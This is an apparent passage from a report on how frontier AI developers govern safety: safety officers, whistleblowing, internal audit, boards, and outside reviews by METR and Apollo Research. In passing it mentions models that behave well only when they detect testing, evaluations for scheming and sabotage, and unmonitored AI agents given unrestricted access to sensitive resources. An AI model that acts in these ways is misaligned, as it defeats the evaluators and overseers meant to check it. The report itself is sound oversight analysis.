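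The chief executive might instead try to replace the officer. Anthropic commits to maintaining the position but not to keeping any particular person in it, and it publishes no rule against dismissing an officer during a dispute. The Trust could do little right away. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

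The officer could cite a firm rule in one situation. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The condition about competitors looks hard to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late November 2026 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

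OpenAI's rules are clearer about who makes the final decision. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a delay and the leadership rejects it, the launch goes ahead unless the board's Safety and Security Committee reverses the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that this committee, then a panel of four led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt releases. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who came from the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the committee can stop a launch only if it hears of the dispute in time. The Institute's comparison records that the committee receives information about decisions and may reverse them, but it records no rule that a launch must wait for the committee's answer.

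Based on the same comparison, a dissenter at the other three companies would have less to rely on. Google DeepMind's councils could withhold approval of a response plan, but the framework doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement between them. At Meta, the argument would take place within the leadership team, and a risk owner at xAI would have no written procedure to invoke.

Anthropic and OpenAI could close most of these gaps with a short rule. If the officer or the advisory group objects to a launch, the company delays it, both sides send written reasons to a committee of the board, and nobody can remove the objector until the committee has answered. The rule would take some time, and an overcautious officer could use it too often. A board could limit the delays by answering quickly, or replace an overcautious officer once the dispute was over.

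It is hard to tell from events how much power the officers have now. Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, and Mathur reports that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei announced the delay himself and said no incident had prompted it. Because the chief executive supported the delay, it does not show whether the officer could have imposed one.

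### One officer or a committee?

The main argument for a single named officer is accountability. Staff know whom to tell, the board knows whom to question, and if something goes wrong the officer can't claim that somebody else was handling it. A refusal is also easier to notice when it comes from one person. On a committee, a member with doubts can go along with the majority, and outsiders may never learn that anyone objected.

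Supporters of committees reply that no single person knows enough. Judging one model can require expertise in virology, software security and the ways a model might deceive its testers. Anthropic's internal experts and reviewers partly make up for this, but the officer still has to decide which expert to believe.

How much extra reviewers help depends on the voting rule. Suppose a launch has a hidden flaw that a single officer has a 60% chance of spotting. If three reviewers with the same chance judge independently and any one of them can stop the launch, the chance of catching the flaw rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If stopping the launch takes a majority, the chance is only about 65%.

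Letting any one member stop a launch leads to more false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of safe launches, they would hold up about 27% of safe launches, compared with 3% under majority rule. Real reviewers are less independent because they usually read the same report by the same team, so adding people would help less.

The other argument for a committee is that a chief executive can wear down one person, move them to another job or leave their post empty more easily than they can do this to eight people at once. OpenAI's transfer of Madry shows how easily a company can reassign a single head, though it may have had ordinary reasons for doing so. But a committee offers less protection than its size suggests if the chief executive appoints all its members, because staff who depend on one boss for promotion may all give way together.

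A developer can have both a committee and a single officer. The committee could write the technical advice and record any dissent, and the officer could then sign or refuse. OpenAI already has an advisory committee, and Anthropic has an officer who signs. Neither has published a rule that protects a person who refuses to sign.

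## What are staff trained to do, and how can they report a breach?

Safety officers depend on what other employees notice and are willing to tell them. A tester may see that a report leaves out a bad result, or an engineer may find that someone has switched off a filter. These employees need to recognize a breach and know whom they can safely tell. Developers have published a fair amount about reporting but very little about training.

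### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has only one sentence on staff training. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI states that it screens employees and contractors and that they are "subject to regular training." The sentence appears under insider threats, so the training is probably about security. OpenAI doesn't specify what the training covers, how often it takes place or whether staff have to pass a test.

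Anthropic discloses even less. None of the eight governance commitments in version 3.4 of its policy concerns training. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding security plans that included educating employees on insider risk and encouraging them to report it. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework for SB 53, it said the framework covers threats, protection of model weights and incident response, but did not mention training.

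Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published nothing more specific. They face little outside pressure to publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators, none of which is about staff training.

The companies may well train their staff thoroughly in private. Banks don't usually publish their training materials either, but their regulators can ask to see them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a public guide for lab staff from outside the companies, summarizes the rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection in California and the EU.

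"Regular training" could mean general awareness training, which teaches all staff what the safety policy requires, how to spot a suspicious email and where to report a problem. It could also mean the further training that people with dangerous or delicate jobs need. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, for example, has to know how to draw out everything a model can do.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Allowing only one attempt would make the model look much weaker than it is.

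Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much, and it began to track such gaps. It concluded from the review that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Neither lesson was about training the testers, though the missing techniques were well known and a short course could have covered them.

Staff also need to rehearse emergencies, because a written plan doesn't show whether the person on duty can carry it out. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for judging how serious an incident is and alerting the right teams, but the company does not disclose whether staff practice it. OpenAI now keeps people on call to stop Astra's tasks, and a drill could measure how long they take to stop one. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included simulated attacks, some of them by insiders, and its job advertisement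 that year mentioned "fire drills" on the policy's procedures. Neither company appears to have published the results of a drill.

Developers could disclose more by using METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template. METR based it mainly on the EU code and included separate headings for testing teams' qualifications, a healthy risk culture and readiness for serious incidents.

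### Does training change what people do?

There seems to be no public study of safety training at an AI developer. The closest large experiment concerns phishing, in which attackers send fake emails to trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. The experiment is relevant because attackers could steal a model's weights by tricking an employee who has access to them.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment at UC San Diego Health that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked on a bad link immediately received one of several kinds of training, except those in the control group, who received none. The researchers also checked whether people who had recently completed the annual security course did better.

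The annual course made no detectable difference. Employees trained on the spot failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and in about three-quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since they finished a lesson they could have closed.

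This is strong evidence about one kind of training, because the experiment was large and randomized and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. AI researchers probably know more about computers than most hospital staff, but they also get busy and distracted, and an attacker needs only one of them to click. A developer should therefore expect little from a yearly security course.

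The result applies less to role-specific training. A tester who practices on real models under an experienced colleague gets hours of feedback, while most of the hospital's employees spent less than a minute on the lesson. The study also did not measure whether people report a breach they have noticed. Reporting depends partly on knowing simple facts, such as whether a channel exists and who reads the reports, and a short course might be enough to teach them.

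Where training is weak or forgotten, a company can change its systems so that a careless person does less damage. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans for model weights, engineers would get only temporary access, and only after a colleague approved their written justification and they confirmed the request on a hardware device. OpenAI also requires approval from more than one person.

Developers could test their training cheaply by copying the hospital experiment. A company could plant a fake breach, such as a test record with an obvious gap, and count how many of the people who open it report it. Anthropic's plans already included fake model weights as bait for intruders, so a planted breach would be a small addition to them.

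### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Suppose an Anthropic engineer finds that a filter described in the latest Risk Report has been off for one large customer for weeks, and that nobody has recorded the change. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations, so this may be a breach. She has several steps open to her:

1. She can ask informally whether it counts as a breach. Anthropic added this route when it revised its reporting policy in February 2026.
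2. She can file a report under her own name or anonymously. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service.
3. She can choose who receives it. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member.
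4. Anthropic investigates promptly, corrects the problem if it substantiates the report, and documents both the report and its findings.
5. The board receives an update every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate. It hears promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may then tell the public too.

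Who receives a report matters because the officer also interprets the policy. An officer who had told the sales team that the filter could stay off would be a poor judge of whether that was a breach. The quarterly updates also help, because a manager who wrongly dismisses a complaint cannot hide its existence from the board.

The policy still sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and does not specify who investigates. Anthropic itself decides whether a safety risk is material, so the board might not hear of the filter for up to three months. Anonymity may also offer little protection in a small team. If only four people knew that the filter was off, her manager would have a one in four chance of guessing who reported it.

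Employees can report only what they can see. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a false statement, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With five readers, it would be about 5%. Real readers are less independent, because each may assume that someone else has already reported the problem.

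The noncompliance policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. An employee who thinks the company is following the Responsible Scaling Policy but still taking too much risk would have to use one of those separate policies.

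### Channels at the other developers

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers 16 questions about whistleblowing. The answers below are the companies' own descriptions of their policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the policy covers | Breaches of law or of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | The same, except misleading outsiders | The same as Anthropic | Breaches of law |
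| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection; also confidentiality for people who give their names | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with no technical protection specified |
| Protection for going outside the company | Broad | Broad | Broad | Only for reports to a regulator |
| Detailed rules on retaliation | Penalties and an investigation procedure | Penalties | Penalties and an investigation procedure | None |

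Google DeepMind described the firmest deadlines. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said a whistleblower may go to the board or regulators if it misses these deadlines. OpenAI and xAI said they had no specific timelines. All four companies said their investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission.

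Some of these answers indicate broader protection than the accompanying details support. OpenAI chose the option for broad protection, which the Institute defined to include disclosures to accredited journalists and civil-society groups in some circumstances. But OpenAI added in a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, and an employee who went to a newspaper could not safely rely on that wording.

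Outsiders can check OpenAI's whistleblowing policy more easily than most other developers' policies. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for published policies and found OpenAI's in full but only fragments from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind later told the Institute that its policy was public, pointing to Google's code of conduct, and mentioned several internal policies that also cover whistleblowing. Anthropic has since published its noncompliance policy. California and EU law also protect whistleblowers, regardless of company policy.

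Figures on how staff use these channels would be more informative than the policies. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates for its board, so it could publish a yearly count of reports, the share it substantiated and how long each took to handle. A count of zero could mean that there were no breaches or that staff were afraid to report one. A company could find out which by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had seen a breach and not reported it.

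### Agreements that keep people quiet

An employee who has left a company may still be bound by agreements she signed there, and two kinds of clause can each stop her from giving a safety warning. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticize the company, even if everything she says is true and already public. A confidentiality clause forbids her to reveal private information.

Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause must leave them free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The right to disclose the clause makes the promise easier to check, because a secret clause could silence the people best able to show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

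That commitment does not cover confidentiality, but in the 2025 survey Anthropic said its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements can limit public disclosure but leave staff free to go to regulators or use internal channels. OpenAI added that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where the company and the employee agree not to criticize each other.

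Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a former employee who published the details of a model's security could help someone steal the model. A right to report to a regulator avoids most of that danger, but it helps only if the regulator has the power and expertise to act. A public warning that a launch was rushed need not include any technical details, so a safety program has much less reason to forbid it.

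A good written policy can also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in 2026, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a breach is likely to give more weight to how the last person who spoke up was treated than to the written policy.

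## What do internal auditors and the board check?

Internal auditors look for problems whether or not anyone has complained, so they can find ones that employees missed or were unwilling to report through a reporting channel. They tell the board what they find. Directors need this help because most of what they know about a model comes from the executives who want to release it.

### The case for internal audit

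Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may find them only after release.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm.
3. Models spread quickly, whether through public access, imitation, open release or theft.
4. Methods for assessing the risks are immature, so some of them will be flawed.
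5. Developers mostly do not follow established practice in risk governance.

The case for auditors depends mainly on the premises about assessment and governance. If some risk assessments are flawed and nobody has the job of finding the flaws, some will remain. Unexpected capabilities, weak safeguards and rapid spread make mistakes more harmful.

A developer may never test for a dangerous capability, or its laboratory results may not hold in real use. Researchers who helped build a model may play down a bad result, and a model may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chose its tests, attend discussions of the results and challenge convenient readings. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, because a pause would cost so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude the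 safeguards are good enough.

Internal audit would also give the board a second source of information. The head of risk gives directors an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells them how far to trust it. Whistleblowers could go to the auditors, because auditors don't answer to the managers involved and can keep sensitive details inside the company.

Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit. First, auditors slow work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. Second, senior managers can use informal pressure to compromise auditors' independence. Third, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing.

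He replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, and points to the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an audit of catastrophic risk would probably not have looked for factual errors in a demonstration. The shortage of qualified people looks like the hardest limit to overcome, though it matters less for some audits. For example, an auditor can check whether a test took place before a launch without knowing any virology.

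### Designing the function

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are accurate and filters block harmful answers | Fast, as attackers find new tricks | High |
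| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions, with the right information | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest and need the least technical skill, so a developer might be tempted to do no others. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax to show the danger of this. Equifax could have done well in an audit of its paperwork alone, because it had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known flaws that it had not patched.

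The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board and propose an audit plan, normally for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. One illustrative plan sets aside 100 days for auditing tests of cyberattack capability, 100 for filters and 80 for incident response. Those three audits alone would take 280 days, which is more than one person works in a year, so a developer with only one internal auditor would leave most of its program unchecked.

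Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once every three releases or so. They recommend updating the audit plan during the year, adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automating checks of controls such as logging. Auditing everything more often would take safety staff away from the work being audited.

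Auditors also need interviews, incident records and technical logs, because policies and organization charts show only what a company intends to do, not what it does. If the company withholds evidence, auditors can give only "limited assurance," a lower level of confidence than the "reasonable assurance" an audit normally aims for. A model's weights are too dangerous to share freely, so Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access. General auditors would read policies, and technical specialists would examine the most sensitive material in an isolated computing environment that prevents copying.

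The choice between employees and outside auditors depends partly on this access. Employees can work inside the company's existing security and get to know its systems, but outsiders may doubt that they will judge their own company impartially. An outside firm has run audits before and can start quickly, but it knows less about the systems, and the company has to share its secrets with more people. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, later used a mix of outside auditors and its own staff, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

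Gomez and colleagues favor having AI developers employ a chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. This seems sensible, because the specialists make up for the shortage of people who know both auditing and AI, while someone inside the company tracks whether problems are fixed. Employees who move from a safety team to the audit team would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had designed.

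### A sample audit

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff begin using it. With invented numbers, an audit of that promise might go like this:

1. **Definition.** The auditor turns the promise into something she can check. "Use" begins when more than 20 employees have access, and testing ends when the safety officer signs the results. Otherwise a manager could argue later that a model was only on trial.
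2. **List.** She takes the list of models from access logs rather than from the safety team, because a model that skipped testing may also be missing from the team's records. She finds 40 deployments in the past year.
3. **Sample.** She draws ten at random. If four of the 40 broke the rule, a sample of ten has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 about a 95% chance. A computer can compare dates for all 40, so she keeps the sample for records that somebody has to read.
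4. **Checks.** She compares the day each model went into use with the day the officer signed, and reads the raw results as well as the summary. She also compares a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use, since engineers may have gone on training it.
5. **Finding.** Eight deployments are in order. Staff began using one model three days before its tests ended, and the tests then found nothing worrying. In the other case, the team tested an early version and staff used a later, more capable one. She rates the late test as a low risk and the untested version as a high one. Interviews reveal a shared cause: any engineer can open access without showing test results.
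6. **Repair.** Management agrees to change the system so that it refuses access to any version without signed results. It names a person responsible and a deadline, and the board receives both the finding and the response.
7. **Follow-up.** After the deadline, the auditor tries to open access to an untested dummy model. If the system lets her, she keeps the finding open and tells the board's audit committee.

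The auditor never has to decide whether a model is dangerous, so people without rare expertise can do the audit. But a company could pass by running poor tests on time, so someone with technical knowledge has to judge the quality of the tests.

### What developers find when they check themselves

As of 2024, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and companies may call the function something else. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Six companies have since promised an internal checking team under the White House accord.

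Anthropic promises to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. It does not specify who does the review, how often, or whether the reviewers report to the board, so it is unclear whether the review is independent of the people it covers. Each Risk Report must discuss any departures from promised safeguards and any missed goals in the company's published safety roadmap.

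In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls from its first year under the policy. It had changed its autonomy tasks, run tests without basic prompting techniques, and finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, it had also relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy then required.

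Anthropic judged that each shortfall posed minimal risk. It dealt with three of the four at least partly by changing the rules. It extended the deadline to six months, clarified an ambiguous passage on the autonomy tests and removed the fixed margin. These changes may have been right, since the teams had used the three extra days to improve their tests and Anthropic found that a three-month cycle put frequency ahead of quality. But Anthropic itself decided how much its missed deadline mattered. The board had to approve the new policy, and an independent auditor could have told the directors whether the old rule was worth keeping.

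The shortfalls disclosed in August 2026 were more serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month gap in protection that Anthropic had disclosed in its Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists other failures from the same document, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would publish them all.

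An auditor could look for a gap like the one in the contractor chats by sending a harmless test question, written to set off the filters, through every route people use to reach the model. This would work only if her list included the contractors' route. An automated daily test could find a gap within a day, while a yearly check can miss one that lasts eleven months.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

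Auditors can only report what they find, so someone with authority has to act on it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust share that authority.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic sends both bodies each approved Risk Report along with staff criticisms of the draft, so directors can see which objections the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer heard.

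On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also formally required regular briefings for the Trust. The power to request a review is valuable because the policy automatically requires one only when a model passes the automated-research threshold, which Williams and Freund call "a very high bar." The Trust can also have the review done in private if publication would be a problem.

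The Trust did not use this power for the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should at least do so next time. The August report was a strong candidate for outside review because it disclosed the gap in the filters and, according to The Next Web, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." The trustees may have had good reasons to wait, but an outside review would have given them an opinion that did not come from management.

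### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch, which gives it more direct power over individual releases than the Trust usually has. The Trust's main power is to choose most of Anthropic's directors, which may change the company's course but is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

Google and Meta appear to have published no equivalent of either body. Google DeepMind's councils worked inside the company and were not board committees, and Schuett says one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, was mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles. Google and Meta could assign their existing internal auditors to AI safety sooner than a younger company could build an audit team. But if an audit at Meta found serious failings, the directors would be dealing with a chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder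 votes.

### Can directors overrule management?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly because they felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, he returned and several of them resigned. Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that nobody can tell whether an internal auditor would have changed the outcome. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but their decision was reversed, in part because they could not persuade the staff that they were right. An auditor's findings, with dates, would have been easier to defend than a general loss of trust.

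Boards are probably limited more by the information they get than by their formal power. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. They can also receive too much information. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi, and would take more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" when several groups send a board uncoordinated reports. He recommends combining the reports where possible, so that directors do not have to reconcile different terms and risk estimates themselves.

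Directors vary in technical expertise. Specialists such as OpenAI's Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can ask whether a test shows what a model can do, which a director with a finance background might not think to ask. But even an expert cannot rerun months of tests between board meetings, so they need someone independent to examine the raw results. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board and the Trust consider a Risk Report, and that it may later require this. Having the reviews by then would help directors most when they must approve the report before the company goes ahead.

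Directors could also ask their auditors to search past decisions for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety objections and for decisions that the safety framework stopped or substantially changed, both of which Gomez and colleagues suggest checking. If the auditors found neither, the result would be hard to interpret, since the company might have been careful from the start or its staff might have stopped objecting. The auditors would then have to interview the people who did the testing.

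## What have outside reviewers been allowed to examine, and what did they find?

Outside reviewers can do some of the work of an internal auditor, and they don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. But the developer controls what they see and what they can publish. Anthropic has given outsiders the most access and the most freedom to publish, mostly in its work with one reviewer, METR.

### Five things people call an audit

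People use the word "audit" for at least five kinds of check. Suppose a developer claims its new model is safe to sell because filters stop almost everyone who asks for help with a nerve agent.

| Kind of check | What the outsider does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Attacks the filters and counts how often they fail | Whether the developer will keep them switched on |
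| Review of the developer's reasoning | Reads the argument and the evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows | Whether the evidence is complete and true |
| Check of procedural compliance | Finds out whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, on time, and sent the results to the right people | Whether the tests were any good |
| Audit against a standard | Compares the filters with requirements that somebody else wrote | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
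| Certificate | States publicly that the company passed such an audit | How narrowly it passed, and what has changed since |

Model evaluations are the most familiar kind of outside review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

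Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Such tests examine the model, so they can't establish whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework.

The other reviews described below mostly examine a developer's reasoning or internal data. None was an audit against an outside standard or led to a certificate.

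### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic promises two outside checks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In one of these, a third party is to review about once a year whether the company followed the policy's procedures. The review does not cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that staff criticisms reached the board, but would not judge whether the model was dangerous.

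An external review of a Risk Report goes deeper, because the reviewer judges the argument itself. Anthropic must obtain one only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. For other reports, according to thezvi, version 3.0 of the policy committed Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. A company could therefore publish weak arguments on schedule and pass the annual check every year without ever having to let an outsider examine those arguments.

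Anthropic appears not to have published a completed procedural review. METR's list of its own publications, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents but none of the company's procedures. Another firm may have done a procedural review privately. Such a review should catch lapses like those Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but the public knows of those lapses only because Anthropic looked for them itself.

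### METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents

METR's series began in October 2025 with a pilot review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Four more reviews followed in March, May, October and November 2026. All four seem to have been voluntary, since Anthropic first announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold that can make a review compulsory.

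In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, which included five passages missing from the public version. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to about two dozen questions. Still, METR had to judge the case mostly from documents that Anthropic had written or selected.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report while METR was reviewing it. METR published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version's content. Revising a report during a review lets the company fix mistakes before more people rely on them, but readers who saw only the corrected version would overestimate how careful the company had been at first. METR avoided this problem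 by publishing both reviews.

The May review was more critical. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not show it. It had three main objections:

- Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents, coarse answer options and questionable framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.
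- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."
- Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated research fully.

A small sample can miss a view that some staff hold. If, hypothetically, 10% of all research staff thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Fifteen "no" answers would therefore be weak evidence that the view was rare, and fourteen "no" answers with one person not responding would be slightly weaker evidence.

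METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented in the original report. It was reasonable to use the later evidence in a May review, but someone deciding in February whether to release the model could not have used it.

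As in March, METR wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This time it advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it.

On 20 October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. In May, too, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted how the company reached it. On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research.

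These reviews came slowly compared with the pace of new models, so a reader who wanted a second opinion before using the model would have had to wait. METR published its March review 29 days after the date on the first version of the sabotage report. The May review appeared at least nine weeks after the February Risk Report, and the two reviews of the August report came at least seven and at least nine weeks after it.

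### Eleven weeks of internal data

Also on 5 November, METR published a separate and much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data and interviewed employees. The data covered training methods, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text. METR called the access "unprecedented," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

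METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still directed the work. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

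Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled in speed. The staff may have overestimated the effect, and METR had warned in May that people do this in such surveys. Faster individual work may also not speed up the whole company as much, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's overall estimate of the speedup as a wider range, roughly 1.3 to 3.

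The study supports METR's objection from May about research speeding up before full automation. Six months later, METR found that the pace of research had doubled while people were still in charge. METR could spot the gap in the argument by reading the February report, but it needed the internal data to tell how much the gap mattered.

Outsiders cannot check most of this work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list in general terms which evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Redaction was a much smaller problem in METR's pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year.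 METR stated in the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. This argument is plausible for a technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for a number such as the share of the acceleration due to AI, because a rival would learn little from it about how to achieve that acceleration.

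After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced the same conclusion on 10 November. METR may have influenced that announcement, but McCandlish had already written that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of where it stood, so the company might have reached this conclusion anyway.

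### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

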